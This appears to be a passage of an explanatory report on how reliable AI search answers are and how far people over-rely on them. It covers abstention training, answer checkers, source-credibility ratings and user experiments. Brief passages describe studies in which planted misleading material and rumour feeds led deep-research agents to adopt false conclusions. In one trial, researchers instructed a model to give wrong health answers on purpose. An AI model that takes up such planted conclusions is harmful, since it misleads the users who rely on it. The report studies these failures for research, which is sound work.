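p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

The researchers set λ to 0.1, so declining is the better choice only if the chance of being right is below about 9 percent. A developer who wanted answers only when that chance is above 75 percent would need to set λ to 3.

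Getting a model to decline the right questions is harder. After EchoSpec training, Qwen2.5-7B declined 37.6 percent of questions when the decisive passage was missing and 27.8 percent when it was there. A version based on Llama-3.1-8B distinguished the two cases better, declining 52.5 and 25.0 percent respectively, but this result comes from a single training run. MADAM-RAG declined 76 percent of questions even when there were no false copies.

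### Checking the finished answer

A second model can check an answer before the user sees it, for example by testing whether each cited page supports its statement. The checker in the audit of health overviews rejected about 91 percent of unsupported statements and 24 percent of supported ones. Suppose a product deleted every statement that this checker rejected. If 43 of 100 statements lacked support, as that audit estimated, the product would delete about 39 unsupported statements and 14 supported ones. If only 11 lacked support, as in the broader audit of AI Overviews, it would delete about 10 unsupported statements and 21 supported ones. The checker would therefore be less useful when fewer statements lack support, because more of what it removed would be sound.

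Even a perfect checker of this kind would have passed the glue advice, and it would also pass an accurate summary of a one-sided selection of sources. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) argues that a deep-research report can be faithful to everything the agent read and still give a skewed picture of the available evidence. Readers can't tell from the report alone whether the skew came from what the search returned, which documents the agent opened, or when it stopped.

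A more ambitious checker would judge whether the conclusion is true. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents read the same feed and voted, and the majority still accepted a rumour more than half the time. Having another model judge the conclusion with access to the original material didn't bring the rate below 50 percent either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents that use the same type of model or source of documents may add much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

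Checks can still reduce errors. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) created 5,933 pieces of credible-looking but misleading material. Language models had recognised every piece as misleading when they checked it separately, but deep-research agents sometimes adopted the false conclusions. Defences before and after the research made this less common but didn't eliminate it. The paper recommends checking evidence each time the agent adds it to its notes or conclusions.

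### Who decides what counts as reliable?

Blocklists, weights and labels all depend on judging which sources deserve trust. EchoSpec avoids rating sources, but its researchers treated Wikipedia as the authority. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of the Chinese Wikipedia who wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history, which nobody exposed for over a decade.

Official sources can fail too. Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but they note that outside interests can lobby or capture an institution, and that people from marginalised groups can be more credible than an institution that ignores them. A system that always ranks government offices first would give poor answers about failings that officials want to hide. Expertise can also matter more than the kind of source. In Hovland and Weiss's 1951 experiment, American readers found the physicist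 J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

Blocking forums removes the first-hand accounts that often appear there, along with the planted advertising. A patient may describe a drug's side effect on Reddit before any health authority has written about it. A single rating for all of Reddit is also too coarse. Research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that well-organised communities there moderate themselves considerably more, while others regularly vote up low-credibility content.

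Ratings of news outlets are politically contested. In the United States, some conservatives accuse the ratings company NewsGuard of treating right-leaning outlets unfairly. If a search product used these disputed ratings to choose pages, they would affect the answers it gave to people who had never heard of NewsGuard.

A system without explicit ratings still favours some sources over others. Its search engine ranks pages partly by quality, and its model has biases of its own, which in tests favoured well-known names and leaned somewhat to the left. Those biases are hard to inspect, and an outlet can't appeal against them. A rating company can publish its criteria and correct its mistakes, and a developer can switch to another company. People who rate sites can also find out who owns them, which helps when a propaganda site looks like an ordinary local newspaper, because a model may have only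 the page's text.

The case for ratings is strongest where people agree on what a good answer is and can check the ratings against it, as with drug doses. It is weaker for political news, where a rater's judgment is harder to separate from the dispute. A system doesn't need one ranking for everything. Pan and colleagues suggest that an organisation could give its own database a high credibility label, so a hospital could rank its drug guidelines above the open web without deciding which newspapers to trust.

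## Do people accept wrong AI search answers?

If the software misses an error, only the reader can catch it. Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept a wrong AI answer, and under-reliance when they reject a correct one.

Suppose someone reads 100 AI answers, 90 of them right and 10 wrong. She accepts 88 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers = 8 / 10 = 80%

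under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers = 2 / 90 ≈ 2%

AI search serves her well on average, since 88 of the 96 answers she accepts are right. But her own judgement doesn't increase the number of right decisions. She correctly accepts 88 answers and correctly rejects 2, for a total of 90, and she would also have been right 90 times if she had accepted every answer.

Overall accuracy becomes an even worse measure of over-reliance as the tools improve. If only one answer in 100 were wrong, a person who believed every answer would still be right 99 percent of the time. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and look only at those. They also need a comparison group without AI, because someone who agrees with a wrong answer may have believed it already. Surveys and browsing records don't identify the wrong answers or include such a group,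 but they cover people's everyday searches, while experiments mostly use questions that the researchers chose.

### What people say

In September 2025 the polling company Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for a British consumer organisation. According to Which?'s *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, 51 percent said they used AI to search the web. Of those users, 47 percent trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, which is about 24 percent of everyone surveyed. Among frequent users the figure was 65 percent. A third of all respondents believed that AI draws on authoritative sources. About a third also considered AI more important to them than ordinary web searching, according to Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*

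Which? finds this trust worrying because the six AI tools it tested scored only 55 to 71 out of 100. But the scores combine accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so a score of 70 doesn't mean that 30 percent of the answers were wrong. Trusting a tool to a reasonable extent may also be sensible for someone who checks the answers that matter. Frequent users trust the tools more, perhaps because using a tool builds trust or because people who trust it use it more.

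People may even trust a text less because they think a machine wrote it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Some participants saw text from Google's AI Overviews presented as an AI answer, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. They then rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was.

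On average, participants trusted the text less when they thought AI had produced it, and were less willing to share it with a friend. The result for trust is fragile, though. It lost its statistical significance in one check, in which the researchers repeatedly reshuffled who counted as belonging to which group. Li and Aral also report a significant drop in trust for only one of the nine questions, about government policy on inflation. (References raised trust in the AI answers even when they were broken or invented, and Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found the same for random citations.)

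People may give an AI answer a lower trustworthiness rating, such as four out of seven, and still act on it, particularly if looking further would take time.

### What people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18 percent of these produced an AI summary. People clicked an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary in 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

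The summaries may not account for the whole difference between 8 and 15 percent, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of search than for others. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 queries in seven countries, Google returned AI results for 49 percent of questions but only 4 percent of navigational searches, in which people want to reach a particular site. Someone who types the name of a bank to reach its login page will usually click a result.

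Suppose people click a result in half of all navigational searches and in 8 percent of the others, whether or not they see a summary. Suppose also that 17 percent of the searches without a summary are navigational, and none of those with one. The click rate without a summary would then be

0.17 × 50 + 0.83 × 8 ≈ 15

percent, and with a summary it would be 8 percent. These are Pew Research Center's two figures, although in this example the summaries have no effect at all. The real summaries probably do have one, but browsing records alone can't separate it from the difference between the searches.

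Pew Research Center also could not be completely sure what people saw. It had a web service repeat the March searches in April to find out which ones produced a summary, and the results pages may have changed in between. It matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary, so it could have missed some clicks on later ones.

Even a perfect record of clicks wouldn't measure over-reliance. If an answer is right, accepting it without checking does no harm. People may also recognise the answer as something they had forgotten, or compare it with the short extracts under the ordinary links without opening any. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which people using ChatGPT visited fewer websites than people using Google but did no worse at the task.

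In Li and Aral's experiment, people who trusted the AI answers more clicked on them more but spent less time on them, so clicking doesn't show that someone has doubts.

Click records are still useful for setting an upper limit on how often people check citations. If people open a cited source in about one visit out of 100, hardly anyone catches a misreported page by following the link in the summary. Most readers who notice an error must do so in some other way, such as from their own knowledge or the other search results.

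### Errors planted on purpose

Experiments can measure over-reliance directly by giving people answers that the researchers know to be wrong. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 US participants played the owner of a delivery service choosing between two cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length. About half used an ordinary search engine, and the rest used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in full sentences. The paper doesn't describe the tool as fetching web pages, so this is evidence about a chatbot without retrieval, not about AI search.

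The first four choices were easy for the model. People using it chose correctly 95 percent of the time and people using ordinary search 92 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and the model's users took about half as long. In the fifth choice, the model tended to get one car's cargo space wrong because it gave the figure with the back seats up when the task called for the seats down. On that choice, 93 percent of people using ordinary search were right, but only 47 percent of those using the model.

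Apparently, none of the model's users noticed the error. The 24 people who chose correctly had received correct figures from the model, and the 27 who chose wrongly had received wrong ones. Which figures they received depended on how they worded the question. Among people who asked only once, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted the task's instructions into the tool, while those who got a right answer had worded the question differently. Nobody who saw the wrong figure looked it up again, although it was a strangely small cargo space for a large car. By the definition above, over-reliance was therefore close to 100 percent.

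The participants had little reason to be careful, since everyone received four dollars whether or not their answers were right. The model is also old. A better one would show people fewer errors, but it might not change how they respond to them.

A newer trial comes much closer to an AI Overview. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, gave 261 people one of three health questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, and whether traction, a way of stretching the spine, helps with lower back pain. Participants could search the live web, open pages and then answer yes or no. One group saw ten ordinary links. Another also saw an overview that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the search results, but the researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the health question. (A third group had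 the same overview and a chatbot that taught them how to check information.)

With ordinary links, 65.9 percent of participants answered correctly, compared with 43.2 percent with the wrong overview. Their confidence was almost the same, at 5.33 out of 7 with the links and 5.27 with the overview.

In the overview group, 56.8 percent agreed with the wrong answer, but this overstates the overview's influence because 34.1 percent gave the same wrong answer without it. A better measure is how many correct answers the overview cost:

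(65.9 − 43.2) / 65.9 ≈ 0.34

If the wrong overview led nobody to the right answer, it misled about a third of the people who would otherwise have been right.

How many people accept an error may depend a great deal on the error. Across all three groups, 89.4 percent were right about melatonin, compared with 41.7 percent for antioxidants and 32.6 percent for traction. Melatonin does help with jet lag, but participants given the false overview read that it doesn't. Only about 9 of the 85 people who got that question answered incorrectly. About two-thirds of the trial's participants were in a group given the false overview, so even if all 9 were in those groups, at most one in six people who had the overview agreed with it.

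The correct answer for the other two treatments is no, but the overview's answer was yes. The ordinary results also leaned towards yes, with about 40 percent of the extracts giving only a positive answer and 19 percent only a negative one. When people's first click was on an extract that gave only one answer, that answer was positive 96.9 percent of the time. Three questions can't establish a rule, but people seem to reject an overview more readily when it contradicts the other results and what they would have guessed, since the contradiction warns them that it may be wrong.

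The trial also provides the fair comparison that Pew Research Center's records lacked, because it assigned overviews at random. The overview reduced the share of participants who opened at least one result from 85.2 percent with ordinary links to 64.2 percent. People who opened a result were right more often than those who didn't, 62 percent compared with 40 percent, but they chose to click and may have been more careful to begin with.

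### After two rounds of good answers

AI search tools are usually right, so most people encounter an error after a run of correct answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this situation with questions about news videos. The 917 participants, from the US and UK, answered three rounds of three questions each. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the videos. For one group, the assistant answered accurately in the first two rounds and then gave plausible false answers in the third.

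Like someone reading an AI overview, a participant can either accept the summary or look at the source, though the task isn't web search and a video takes longer to check than a page. The table shows the share of correct answers for videos of one to five minutes. Some of the figures are calculated from the differences that the researchers report.

| | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
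|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 86.2% | 49.6% |
| Accurate assistant | 93.3% | 85.0% |
| False assistant | 81.1% | 17.1% |

People who had watched the relevant part of the video mostly resisted the assistant's false answers. Among people who hadn't watched it, those given false answers were right far less often than those who had no assistant. Confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

Some participants became suspicious. For short videos, 15.7 percent of those with the false assistant asked it and then checked the video, compared with 7.9 percent of those with the accurate one. For long videos, the figures were 13.8 and 9.9 percent. But those who checked were a small minority, and Møller and colleagues stress that the earlier good answers had built trust, so a tool that was wrong from the start might have misled fewer people.

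Accepting the assistant's answers could still be a reasonable habit. For someone who isn't going to watch the video anyway, an assistant that is wrong in a share w of cases improves accuracy as long as

85.0 × (1 − w) + 17.1 × w > 49.6

which holds until it is wrong about half the time. But the assistant also changes whether people watch. In the group without one, people watched the relevant part for about 75 percent of the questions. With the false assistant and long videos, they watched it for only about 40 percent. If people watch that little with an accurate assistant too, average accuracy is 0.4 × 93.3 + 0.6 × 85.0, or about 88 percent, when the assistant is right, and about 43 percent when it is wrong. Without an assistant it is about 77 percent. The assistant is then worth having only if

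88 × (1 − w) + 43 × w > 77

or until it is wrong about a quarter of the time. This is a rough estimate, since the 75 percent covers short videos as well. It does show how a tool can be useful to someone who would never have checked the source and harmful to someone who would have.

### When people can check anything they like

Yazan and colleagues let people check a chatbot's answers elsewhere, as they can in most real searches. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance with web search turned on, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for Google results, or use any other website or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

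Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree. Allowing for other differences, the odds that they agreed with the chatbot were about three times as high when it was right. On that estimate, someone who accepted half the wrong answers would accept about three-quarters of the right ones. The chatbot still influenced participants strongly. The odds of a correct final answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot had given the correct answer first.

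Checking doesn't seem to have helped the participants much. Eighty-seven percent looked beyond the chatbot's first answer at least once, most often by visiting ordinary websites, but people who visited more of these sites were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people started from the chatbot's answer and stopped once they found one page that agreed with it.

Another explanation is that, for each question, the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. For example, one question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, but a list on Wikipedia also put Venezuela ahead, so a participant who carefully checked it would have found the error confirmed. This is a hard test of checking, but a realistic one for AI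 search, because the false page that misled the tool may be among the first that a doubtful reader finds.

Yazan and colleagues recommend checking answers with other AI tools, but their own analysis gives little support for this advice. People who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than people who used fewer, yet the same person was no more accurate on questions where they used more of them than usual. People who consult several AI tools may simply be better at such questions.

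The researchers also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions. Those who had a chatbot checked less and answered less accurately than those who had none. Searching the web made chatbot users less likely to agree blindly and improved their accuracy, but overall they still did worse than the group without a chatbot.

### Who accepts more errors?

Whether people check depends more on the person than on the question. In the test by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. There was no measurable difference in how often people checked right and wrong chatbot answers. People who said they trusted chatbots were less likely to check elsewhere and more likely to agree with the chatbot, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One participant,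 who used ChatGPT throughout the day, said they trusted it "kind of blindly". The researchers measured trust only after the test, so the trust people reported may partly reflect how the test had gone.

Frequent chatbot users trusted chatbots more, as in the British survey, but they also knew more about how chatbots work, measured by familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". People with more of this knowledge gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong. They didn't check more often, so they may have been better at judging what they found. A survey that measures only trust would therefore make frequent users look more gullible than they may be.

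Li and Aral found that college graduates and people who had worked in the technology industry trusted AI answers more than others did. Republicans also trusted them more than Democrats did. But the experiment measured trust in the answers as a whole, so it can't show which of these groups would have believed more errors.

People who know a little about a subject may be more likely to accept wrong answers than people who know nothing about it. In the chatbot test, people who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept a wrong answer about it. But participants rated their familiarity at only about 2 out of 7 on average, so few can have been experts. In the health trial, familiarity made no difference. Familiarity could do harm when it includes a mistaken belief. When Which? asked how to invest "my £25k annual ISA allowance", referring to a British tax-free savings account, ChatGPT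 and Copilot gave advice without mentioning that the limit was £20,000. A user who really believed the limit was £25,000 would have had no reason to doubt the reply.

A chatbot's friendly tone may also affect whether people accept its answers. Half the participants in the chatbot test got a version that began its answers with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. This roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth specifically makes people accept errors, but the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance. A simpler interpretation is that people agree more with a friendly chatbot whether it is right or wrong.

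None of these experiments tested whether people are more careful when the stakes are higher, as one would expect. Participants lose nothing if they are wrong about traction. A patient with back pain might read more pages or ask a doctor, but might also be more eager to believe that the treatment works. In the British survey, 19 percent of people said they always or often relied on AI for medical advice, 17 percent for financial advice and 12 percent for legal advice.

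People become more careful with a tool once they have seen it fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. Those who saw more errors used it less. Surprisingly, errors on easy tasks didn't put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. But people can see when a diagram is faulty, while a false sentence about back pain looks like a true one. In the experiment with cars, people who had used the faulty model never noticed its error, so they rated its reliability about as highly as the others rated ordinary search.

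### Rejecting right answers

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject correct answers. When participants in the chatbot test thought a question was too hard for the chatbot, they were much less likely to accept its answer, even if it was right. Yazan and colleagues see this as under-reliance caused by a low opinion of chatbots. But participants rated the difficulty only after answering, so some may have rejected the chatbot's answer first, perhaps because of a misleading web page, and then concluded that the question was too hard for it.

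In written comments, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default, and 19 said they trusted them. Some of those who distrusted chatbots consulted websites for every question and preferred the websites whenever they disagreed with the chatbot. But websites can mislead too. In a series of 2024 experiments that the researchers cite, searching online to check false news stories made people more likely to believe them.

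Half the chatbot's answers in this test were wrong, so doubting an answer was justified far more often than it would be with a tool that is usually right. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, as in the earlier example, a reader who rejects one in five without being able to tell which are wrong will on average reject 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones. Her over-reliance falls from 100 to 80 percent, the same rate as the reader at the beginning, but she now makes the right decision on only 74 answers instead of 90.

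## Does it work to treat AI as a co-pilot and leave the filtering to a person?

A reader who rejects AI answers at random loses more right answers than wrong ones, so doubt alone is a poor filter. The usual advice is to treat the AI as a co-pilot and keep a person in charge. That person uses what the AI writes as a draft or an aid, and checks it before relying on it.

According to the magazine Success, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the BBC that AI systems are prone to errors and that people should use them alongside other sources and "not blindly trust everything they say".

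Leo Lo, dean of libraries at the University of Virginia, adds in *How to know if you can trust an AI's answer* that the right check depends on the kind of answer. For a factual answer, such as the chemical symbol for gold, he advises following the link to a suitable source. An interpretive answer needs more, because it depends on which evidence went into it. When Lo asked Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers, the AI answer gave a limit of two hours, with a note that quality and context matter more. The American Academy of Pediatrics sets no exact amount for teenagers, so confirming the number wouldn't settle the question. Lo suggests asking for the strongest evidence for a different conclusion.

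His other two kinds are texts that the AI composes and advice on what to do. A eulogy can be grammatically perfect and still sound nothing like the person who reads it out. Whether to take aspirin every day depends on the user's age, medical history and risk of bleeding, which the AI doesn't know unless the user supplies them.

These last examples are the best support for the co-pilot view. Filtering web pages can't determine whether a eulogy suits a family or whether aspirin suits a patient. The user has the missing information and has to live with the result, which is a reason to leave the decision to them. But they may not notice when an answer misstates a medical guideline, and a good decision about aspirin depends on getting such facts right.

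### What a check involves

To filter out a false claim, a reader has to notice that it is doubtful, open the page it came from, decide whether to trust that page, and look for independent reports. Bink and colleagues describe a similar routine that digital literacy teachers use, called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace the claim to its original context.

Some errors need fewer steps than others. If the answer misreports a good page, noticing the claim and opening the page may be enough. If it faithfully repeats a false page, the reader needs all four. Suppose she manages each step 80 percent of the time. Her chance of catching a misreported page is

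0.8² = 0.64

and her chance of catching a faithfully repeated falsehood is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

So someone who is fairly good at every step would still miss most errors like the glue recipe.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs that users were checking answers in real conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. They had a language model classify users' replies to checkable claims and recommendations. In 28.7 percent of 368,644 such replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

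That is far more than the 1% of visits in which Google users clicked a source in an AI summary, but the two figures measure different things. The chat records don't show clicks or searches elsewhere, and they leave out everyone who read an answer and wrote nothing more. Many of the conversations were about writing or technical problems. A user who asks "Are you sure?" is also asking the same system that made the claim.

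About 31.9 percent of the answers also appealed to some outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33 percent contained a written web address. Part of this gap may exist because the collections of conversations didn't all preserve sources in the same form. Still, a phrase such as "according to the agency's official notice" can reassure readers even when the answer doesn't link to the notice.

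### Who should do the checking?

One objection to the co-pilot view is that it makes users do the developer's work. If 100,000 people receive the same wrong answer and each needs a minute to check it, together they spend nearly 1,700 hours on an error that the developer could correct once. They are also poorly equipped to find it, because people usually ask about things they don't know. In the trial by Bink and colleagues, one participant wrote "if i knew that i wouldnt need you" to a chatbot that was coaching them in how to check information.

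Summaries also remove some of the material people use to check an answer. Biswas and Lin point out that ordinary search gives users documents to compare, while a conversational assistant often presents a finished answer before it shows any sources. The pizza thread had the joke and the sensible reply on one page, but a reader of the overview would have needed a reason to look for the thread.

The comparison with a co-pilot also suggests that the user chose to have one, but Lo typed his questions into ordinary Google search and the AI answers "simply arrived". Pichai told the BBC that because AI makes mistakes, people also use Google Search. But Google now puts an AI answer at the top of many searches, so someone who does this may end up checking one AI answer against another.

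Checking is still useful, because a developer can't correct an error that nobody has noticed and can't know every user's circumstances. But the developer decides how easy checking is. Li and Aral conclude that the design of the interface matters as much as the reliability of the model, and several trials have tested designs meant to help people check answers.

### Sources and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three links to sources, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not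 to search the web.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a good aid should do. (Wrong answers did so well because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people get right unaided.)

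Adding sources helped less when the answer also included an explanation, as AI search answers usually do. Sources cut acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points without an explanation, but by only about 6 points with one, from 82.8 to 76.9 percent.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened at least one were right 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had sources and opened none. Opening a source seems to help, although the people who did so may also have been more careful in other ways. But they were still wrong in nearly two-thirds of these cases. The researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate, so bad sources don't explain the errors. Perhaps some people opened a page and didn't find the sentence that mattered.

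This trial doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Aral's finding that references raise trust even when they are broken or invented, because Li and Aral asked how trustworthy an answer seemed, not whether people ended up right. Kim and colleagues also found that sources made people more confident. After a wrong answer without an explanation, participants' confidence in their own final answer averaged 4.92 out of 7 without sources and 5.43 with them. Links can therefore make readers more confident and also help them find mistakes, provided they open the links and the pages are good.

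Ding and colleagues more clearly separated a citation's appearance from its content. About 300 people asked ChatGPT their own questions. For some, software searched the web for pages that matched the finished answer and attached them as citations, so the model had not used those pages. Others got citations that belonged to a different participant's question. People looked at a citation for only 9.8 percent of the answers that had one, even when looking included holding the mouse over the number to see the web address.

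When people looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citation (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10). This suggests that even a glance at the address can remove the undeserved trust a random citation creates. But people checked only 193 answers, and those who looked may already have been suspicious.

Readers can spot some errors without opening a source. Three of Theta's 12 wrong answers with explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3 percent of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The comparison covers only three questions, but it is discouraging because people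 usually accepted answers they could have refuted from the text in front of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such contradictions.

The best design also depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose Theta were right 90 percent of the time and people behaved as they did in the trial. With sources alone, the share of correct final answers would be

0.9 × 73.4 + 0.1 × 31.8 ≈ 69

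percent, and with an explanation as well it would be about 74 percent. But someone who simply accepted every answer would be right 90 percent of the time. People might accept more answers from a more accurate assistant, so these numbers aren't a forecast.

### Warnings and expressed doubt

A product could also mark the parts of an answer that have low confidence. Li and Aral highlighted low-confidence parts of some AI answers in orange. In others, they also highlighted high-confidence parts in green. Both versions lowered people's trust, although orange alone lowered it more. People who saw highlighted answers also clicked less and spent less time on the results than people who saw a plain AI answer, so their doubt did not lead them to check more.

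Lower trust is useful only if people mainly distrust the wrong answers, and Li and Aral didn't measure whether they did. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised trial that came closer to measuring this. With AI advice, 400 participants answered logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated quantities in images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some set-ups, but they generally didn't make people better at knowing when to follow the advice. In some set-ups, people became more confident after misjudging whether to rely on it.

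Telling people how a product works can have the wrong effect. Li and Aral showed one group Google's explanation of its AI Overviews, which mentions both their limitations and the "high quality web results" behind them. On average, the explanation didn't affect trust, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, the group that would most need a warning.

A more forceful method is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that research on AI-assisted decisions has found that this reduces over-reliance. AI search pages do the opposite and put the AI's answer at the top. Committing first would also be a nuisance, and often impossible, for someone who has no idea what the answer is. *VArify* (2026) points out that such interruptions encourage people to reflect but don't show them where the error is.

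### A coach beside the search results

Bink and colleagues tried to teach people to check while they were searching. In their trial on health questions, 92 of the 261 participants saw the deliberately false AI overview together with a chatbot called the Digital Literacy Copilot. The chatbot refused to answer the medical question and instead suggested ways of judging sources, such as leaving a page to find out what others say about it.

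With the coach, 52.2 percent of participants answered correctly, compared with 43.2 percent with the false overview alone and 65.9 percent with ordinary links. The 9-point gain over the overview alone has a margin of error of about 15 points either way because the groups were small, so the coach may have helped a good deal or done slight harm. The researchers suggest that it may have offset the false overview, because the coached group's score didn't differ significantly from that of the group with ordinary links. But the coached group still scored nearly 14 points lower, and the trial was too small to show that the two groups did equally well.

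All but three of the 92 participants used the coach, for an average of about five exchanges and three minutes. But only 42.4 percent then opened a search result, compared with 64.2 percent of those who had the overview without a coach. They spent their time discussing how to check instead of checking. The researchers expected the whole study to take seven minutes and paid one pound for it, so three minutes was a large part of the time people were prepared to give.

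The coach also had no access to participants' searches or results, so it could explain how to recognise a poor source but couldn't identify one on their screens. One participant took a secure web connection as a sign that a site was trustworthy, although an untrustworthy site can have one too.

Some participants liked the approach, and one wrote that it "made me think rather than just searching without thinking". But many wanted direct answers, and one wanted the chatbot to do all the research and report an accurate summary, which is what the AI overview was meant to do. The coached group was also slightly less confident than the others, though not significantly. Since the trial tested one question straight after one session, it can't show whether people would check better a month later.

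### Why attention lapses

Researchers who study pilots and doctors use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow automated advice and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two errors that result from it. People commit an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as a suggestion to add glue to the sauce, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't mention it. Checking citations does little about omissions, because a warning left out of a health answer leaves no claim or link to check.

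Attention lapses most easily under ordinary working conditions. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has been generally reliable, when they are multitasking, and at the end of a shift. People often use search engines while doing something else, so similar lapses are likely.

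Some inattention is also reasonable. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, k the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of acting on the error and c the cost of the check. Checking pays off on average when

e × k × L > c

Suppose checking an answer takes one minute and catches three errors in four. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, checking saves time on average when an undetected error would waste more than about 13 minutes. If only 1 percent are wrong, that threshold rises to about 133 minutes. As the tools improve, people have good reason to check fewer answers, so a careful reader is less likely to see the errors that remain.

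In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this tension and tested it on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 résumés, and he randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, recruiters with better AI spent less time and effort on the applications and judged them less accurately than those with worse AI. Harvard D3 reports that recruiters with better AI were also more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

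A small example shows how better AI can lead to worse results. Suppose an AI is right 85 percent of the time, and an alert person corrects half its mistakes. Together they are right in

0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925

or 92.5 percent of cases. A better AI is right 90 percent of the time, but the person relaxes and corrects only a tenth of its mistakes:

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.91

or 91 percent. This can't go on for ever, since an AI that was right 99 percent of the time would beat both pairs without any help. Nor would it make sense to give people poor tools to keep them awake. But it means that a company can't measure its AI's accuracy alone, assume that users will catch some fixed share of the errors, and add the two together.

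### How many errors would be left?

Take 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. The reader checks one answer in five, and a check catches three errors in four. On average, the number of errors left is

10 − 10 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 8.5

She makes 20 checks to remove one and a half errors.

This assumes that a check can catch any of the ten. But suppose four of them faithfully repeat a false page, and her check consists of opening the cited page. For those four, the page confirms the error. Only six are left for her to catch, and the number remaining is

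10 − 6 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 9.1

She now makes about 22 checks for every error she removes. If she checked all 100 answers, 2.5 errors would remain in the first case and 5.5 in the second. When enough of the errors come from false pages, a reader can open every citation and still miss more than half of the errors. Opening the page may also make her more confident.

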